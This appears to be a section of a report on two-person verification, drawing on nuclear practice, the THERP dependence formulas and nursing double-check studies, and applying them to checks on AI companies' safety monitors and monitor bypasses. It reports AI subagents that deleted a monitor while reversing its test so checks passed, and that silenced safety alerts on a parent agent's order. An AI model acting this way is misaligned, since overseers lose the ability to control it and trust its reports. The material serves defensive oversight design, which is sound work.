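People often confuse these practices. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) collected definitions from several hazardous industries and found little agreement. In hospitals, "double-checking" can mean looking over one's own work, going through it with a colleague, or having the colleague review it alone. An AI company whose policy only requires a "two-person check" might think it is protected against a rogue administrator when a colleague is only glancing at a screen.

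### Returning equipment to service

After the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told plants to have a second qualified person verify the positions of valves and switches when safety equipment returned to service. Plants could skip this if a functional test proved that everything was in the right position. But the test has to cover the whole path. Staff at Three Mile Island tested the emergency pumps with the valves closed, so a pump could pass its test even though no water could reach the steam generators.

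The US Department of Energy (DOE), which oversees nuclear laboratories and weapons sites, has similar rules. Its assessors can observe independent verification when, for example, workers align valves and switches before returning equipment to service (DOE, 1996). The assessors should see the two people separated in time and distance. If the two walk to the valve together, the second person sees what the first one does and hears why, and is likely to accept it.

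A verifier can't check some work afterwards and has to watch it instead. For example, a verifier who looks at a bolted cover can't tell whether somebody tightened the bolts in the right order. Similarly, once somebody at an AI company has deleted old logs, nobody can inspect them to find out whether they were the right ones to delete.

DOE's *Good Practices* (1993) advises that independent verification is important for certain systems but not necessary for every piece of equipment in a facility. Even a careful verifier can miss an error in the written requirement, because verification compares the equipment with that requirement. A verifier using the outdated procedure that led to the 1993 bypass at Three Mile Island might have confirmed that the valves were in the positions it specified.

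### The THERP formulas

The value of a second check depends on how likely it is to fail when the first person has already made a mistake. The best-known way to estimate this comes from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out for the NRC in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (draft 1980, final version 1983).

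THERP has five levels of dependence. In the formulas, k is the chance that the second person would fail if the first person's failure had no influence. The last two columns assume that each person has an error probability of 0.01.

| Dependence | Second person's chance of failing after the first has failed | With k = 0.01 | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.01 | 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) |
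| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 (1 in 1,700) |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 (1 in 660) |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.505 | 0.005 (1 in 200) |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 (1 in 100) |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five are versions of one formula. If a is the degree of dependence, written as a fraction, the second person's chance of failing is:

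a + (1 − a) × k

One way to read this is that the second person always repeats a fraction a of the first person's errors and has the usual chance of missing each of the others. The fraction a is 5% for low dependence, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high. Even low dependence makes a joint failure six times as likely as it would be with independent people. At high dependence, the second person only halves the number of errors.

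The second person's basic error rate can also differ from the first's. In one of Swain and Guttmann's examples, a technician takes a backup diesel generator offline every Monday for a test and forgets to put it back online one time in a hundred. An inspector who checks straight afterwards misses the error one time in ten. If nobody looks again until the next Monday, this error keeps the generator offline 0.1% of the time on average. A further check on the fifth day, which misses the error one time in twenty, reduces that to about 0.06% because it shortens an outage that would otherwise last the whole week.

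The analyst chooses a level of dependence by considering how close together the two actions are in time and space, and how similar the two people are in training, status and responsibility. Swain and Guttmann advise choosing the higher level when in doubt. They regard complete dependence between two people as unusual, and zero dependence as even more unusual.

The handbook also covers one person who repeats an error. A technician who sets up the test equipment wrongly will miscalibrate the first of three instruments. Swain and Guttmann judged that if the second instrument also seemed to need adjusting, the technician would become suspicious and recheck the setup nine times in ten. If the setup is wrong one time in a hundred, all three instruments end up wrong about one time in a thousand, compared with one in a million if the three errors were independent and each had a one-in-a-hundred chance.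 An engineer who restores three AI monitors by hand might likewise notice the same oddity twice and stop, but a script that restores all three from one faulty settings file would continue unless someone had written a check for the problem.

### How much of THERP is judgement

Swain and Guttmann chose the 5%, 14% and 50% by judgment rather than measurement, using values they thought would give believable answers for nuclear plants. They had dropped an earlier scheme that put low, moderate and high dependence at about 25%, 50% and 75% because the step from zero to low dependence was much too large. They called the new values interim and hoped others would check them. Real data, where available, should take precedence over the model.

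According to Yang and Park, analysts still use the formulas unchanged more than forty years later. Yang and Park tried to estimate the degree of dependence from an experiment in which student operators started up a simulated reactor. They counted how often someone who failed one step also failed a later one. In eight example pairs of steps, the estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, well above THERP's value for low dependence.

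The results are preliminary. Each of the eight pairs had only 12 to 16 trials and one or two joint failures. Yang and Park also took the basic error rate from another method instead of measuring it. The experiment looked at successive steps by the same operator, which may be more closely linked than one person's work and another's check of it. Dependence was lower when the two steps used different parts of the display. This may still be useful for verification, because it fits the idea that a verifier should use different evidence from the person who did the work.

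Herberger and Boring criticise THERP because its five levels do not cover the range of dependence consistently. The NRC has since developed a model that examines how the first failure changes the conditions for the next action. For an AI company, examining those conditions may be more useful than choosing one of the five levels. For example, if the first engineer's mistake also produces a report that everything is fine, the second engineer starts with false information.

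THERP is therefore useful for comparing ways to organise a check, but a company should not present "1 in 1,700" in a safety case as an observed rate.

### Double-checks of medicines

Most of the evidence on how well people check each other comes from hospitals. Two nurses often have to check a dangerous medicine before one of them gives it to a patient, and researchers can watch them do it or plant errors for them to find.

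Douglass and colleagues published a randomised trial in 2018 in which 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses treated a simulated patient. They planted two errors, a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight and a vial of the wrong medicine. The wrong dose was caught by 9% of the nurses with a single check and 33% with a double-check. For the wrong vial, the rates were 54% and 100%.

Two independent checkers who each caught 9% of the wrong doses would together catch about 17%, so the pairs did better than independence predicts. With so few pairs this could be chance, and the confidence interval for the dose error included no benefit. The nurses also knew that someone was observing them. Even so, two-thirds of the double-checks missed the wrong dose. The second check may have helped most when the error was easy to see, since nurses could see the wrong vial but had to do a calculation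 to find the wrong dose.

Other simulations had worse results. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step but missed the error. In the other 15, their check apparently didn't include that step, so paying closer attention to what they did check would not have been enough. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation about giving opioids, participants carried out a median of one of the seven items in the double-check. They checked the dose more often than any other item, but only 48% of participants checked it.

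A study by Westbrook and colleagues, published in 2021, gives the clearest picture of real wards. Observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital while they gave 5,140 doses. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these, and the nurses nearly always did one:

| Type of check, where the rules required a double-check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed, meaning that one nurse gave the other information that could influence the check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
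| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

For these doses, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and errors. They estimated that the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. An audit of signatures would have shown excellent compliance with the rule, even though almost none of the checks were independent. Only 36 checks were independent, too few to show whether independence would have reduced errors.

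When the rules did not require a double-check, nurses chose to do one for about a quarter of the doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Perhaps people check more carefully when they decide for themselves that a check is worthwhile. But the nurses who asked for a double-check may have been more careful anyway or had more time.

Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of double-checking in 2020 and rated only three as good. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses carried out the check. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* describes a systematic review that likewise found not enough evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most comparisons also did not establish whether the second check was independent.

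Surveys add little evidence on whether double-checking prevents errors. *Medical error in neonatal units* asked 89 Italian units about their rules and errors. Units that double-checked the preparation of only the most dangerous medicines had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked all medicines. But units with no double-checks did not differ significantly from those that checked all medicines. A unit may have introduced checks because it had errors, or may report more errors because it looks for them.

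These studies concern medicines, where a nurse often has to recalculate a dose from the same prescription and has no harmless way to test whether the medicine is right. But an engineer at an AI company can test a monitor by sending a planted event through it and checking the result. The hospital studies are therefore strong evidence against checks that consist of reading and signing, but weaker evidence about checks in which the second person runs a test.

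Nuclear staff have the same weaknesses, though. Watson and Sides found no evidence on how well the industry's verification methods work. At a nuclear company in Britain they advised, two-person checks had become a superficial routine. Staff assumed somebody else would find any error, the shirking Sagan warned about, and they hesitated to challenge senior colleagues. The routine had also lowered their opinion of other safety checks, including independent verification.

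### Two parties at AI companies

AI companies already use two-person authorisation to protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic recommended that nobody at an AI company have lasting access to critical systems, and that employees instead ask a colleague for temporary access and give a business reason. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025 for the release of Claude Opus 4, it listed two-party authorisation for access to weights among its controls.

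The same two-person rule could protect the off switches of monitors, but a company has to apply it to them explicitly. An employee who needs a second person's approval to copy model weights may still be able to remove everyone from the log alert's paging list without it.

Code review is the more common form. Many software companies require a second engineer to approve a change before it is added to the main program. This combines authorisation with inspection, and it could have stopped the deletion of a monitor on 6 October 2026 before the new code went into use. But the reviewer normally reads the author's description first, so the check is primed in the same way as the nurses'. The subagent had reversed the test for the monitor, so the tests passed, and a reviewer who also read that the migration was complete would have had little reason to look further.

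Three settings can strengthen code review for this purpose. Any change to a monitor, its recipients or its tests should need approval from the people responsible for that monitor. The approval should lapse if the author changes the code afterwards. If an agent wrote the change, the approver must not be the person who gave it the task. Otherwise, the system may record two identities, the agent's and the approver's, even though only one person made the decision.

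Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires two-person verification when AI systems identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in camera footage with a database. Nobody may act on such an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, which could exclude many of the cases with the most serious consequences.

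The requirement was originally due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and that the new date for this category is 2 December 2027. The requirement does not cover the monitoring of AI agents, but it is a useful model because it calls for separate verification and not just two signatures. However, the Act does not specify whether the second person may see the first person's answer.

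### Restoring a bypassed monitor

Suppose an engineer has repaired the overnight coding agent's reasoning monitor. While testing the repair, the engineer sent all alerts to a practice list so that nobody would get a false page. Alerts are still going to that list. The engineer reports, "Monitor restored, test finding detected, page received." All of this is true, but the page arrived on the practice list.

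A second engineer who reads the report and opens the monitor's settings will see that the monitor is running and that its list of recipients has a name on it. This check is close to high dependence, meaning that the second engineer will miss about half of the faults the repairer misses. If the repairer leaves a fault like this one time in a hundred, it will get past both people about one time in two hundred.

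Independent verification would go differently:

1. The second engineer receives the name of the component and nothing else about the repair.
2. From a protected list of requirements, they learn that the monitor must cover both copies of the agent and page the engineer on call within five minutes.
3. They start a harmless test agent whose reasoning contains a remark about borrowing another department's key, together with a code word that they have just made up.
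4. They phone the engineer on call and ask for the code word.
5. They repeat the test on the path that the second copy of the agent uses.
6. They record the results, and only then read the repairer's report and look for differences.

The check fails at step 4 because the engineer on call has not received the alert. The code word distinguishes the new alert from an old one or one from the repairer's own test. The group of components stays reserved in the bypass lock until someone corrects the recipients and the second engineer repeats the test.

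The second engineer's test will miss some faults. Suppose it cannot detect 5% of the faults a repairer might leave, such as a monitor that still reacts to remarks about keys but no longer to remarks about weakened tests. If the second engineer also misses 1% of the remaining faults, the chance of missing a given fault is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%, which is THERP's value for low dependence. The fault then survives both people about one time in 1,700. To reduce that chance, the company has to widen the test, for instance by choosing at random from a collection of planted remarks that the repairer has not seen.

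The bypass lock already sends its own test event before it releases a group. That may be enough for a routine bypass, and it takes up nobody's time. A second person helps most when the repair has changed something the automatic test depends on, or when the test itself might be wrong. At Three Mile Island in 1979, for example, a control room light misled the crew, and it would have shown the same wrong status however often they checked it.

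### An AI model as the second party

An AI model could carry out most of the six steps, and it would not skip step 5 out of tiredness or haste. Using a model for independent verification seems reasonable if it runs under its own identity, gets the requirements from a place the repairer cannot edit, and keeps the raw results for a person to inspect. An ordinary script would be better for the parts that need no judgement.

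Authorisation is harder because the second party must be able to refuse. On 3 October the OpenAI subagent objected to silencing the safety alerts but did it because its parent agent ordered it to. A model's agreement does not count as a second approval if the model takes instructions from the requester, or if the requester can change its instructions, choose which model answers or keep asking until one copy agrees, because one credential then controls both approvals.

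An agent's request needs particular care. If the agent has misread its instructions, a copy of the same model may misread them for the same reason and approve the request. A model from another company may not be much more independent, since judges from different companies often missed the same actions. And if the company is worried that its models tend to evade monitoring, it would make little sense to let one of them give the second approval for disabling a monitor.

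A model can still be useful as an additional approver that can block a request but cannot replace a person's approval. Anthropic's paid testers stopped far fewer dangerous commands than its classifier did, so a person alone may be a weaker approver than a model. If both must agree, the model's errors can delay work but cannot let through anything the person would have stopped. This holds only while the person reads the requests, and people may read less carefully once they know a model has approved them. The company could show them the model's answer only after they have given their own.

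### Approval fatigue

After fifty or more requests, Anthropic's testers were stopping only about 5% of dangerous commands. If approvers at an AI company tired in the same way, they would let about 95% of bad requests through, and the two-person rule would give little more protection than a one-person rule. Approvers might do better with requests from colleagues, which are less frequent than an agent's commands, but they might also be more reluctant to refuse a colleague.

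An attacker can deliberately wear down an approver with repeated requests. In September 2022, Uber reported that someone with a contractor's password had repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The contractor refused at first but eventually accepted one, which let the attacker in. A system for approving bypasses should therefore limit how often anyone can repeat a refused request, and raise an alarm when there is a burst of requests.

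Checks also take time. In the study by Westbrook and colleagues, each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes. At that rate, a company that had a second person verify each of 1,500 monitoring components every week would need 160 hours for the work, or about four engineers working full time. The engineers would find almost nothing wrong on most days, so the checks would become routine. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, lists heavy workloads, interruptions, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary among the reasons nurses skip double-checks.

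Automatic tests can handle the weekly checks, so people only need to verify overrides, changes to the alert recipients, and components that have no redundant partner. Approval can also require more than clicking a button. For example, the approver can be asked to name the components that will still be working during the bypass, which requires checking the system.

Planted cases can test approvers as well as reviewers. The company can occasionally send approvers a request they ought to refuse, such as a bypass of the classifier while the log alert is out. It should intercept any approval so that the bypass never takes effect. If the company sends one such request a week, it will probably be able to identify a team that refuses only half of them within a month or two. It could not do this from signatures alone, because a tired approver's signature looks the same as an attentive one's.
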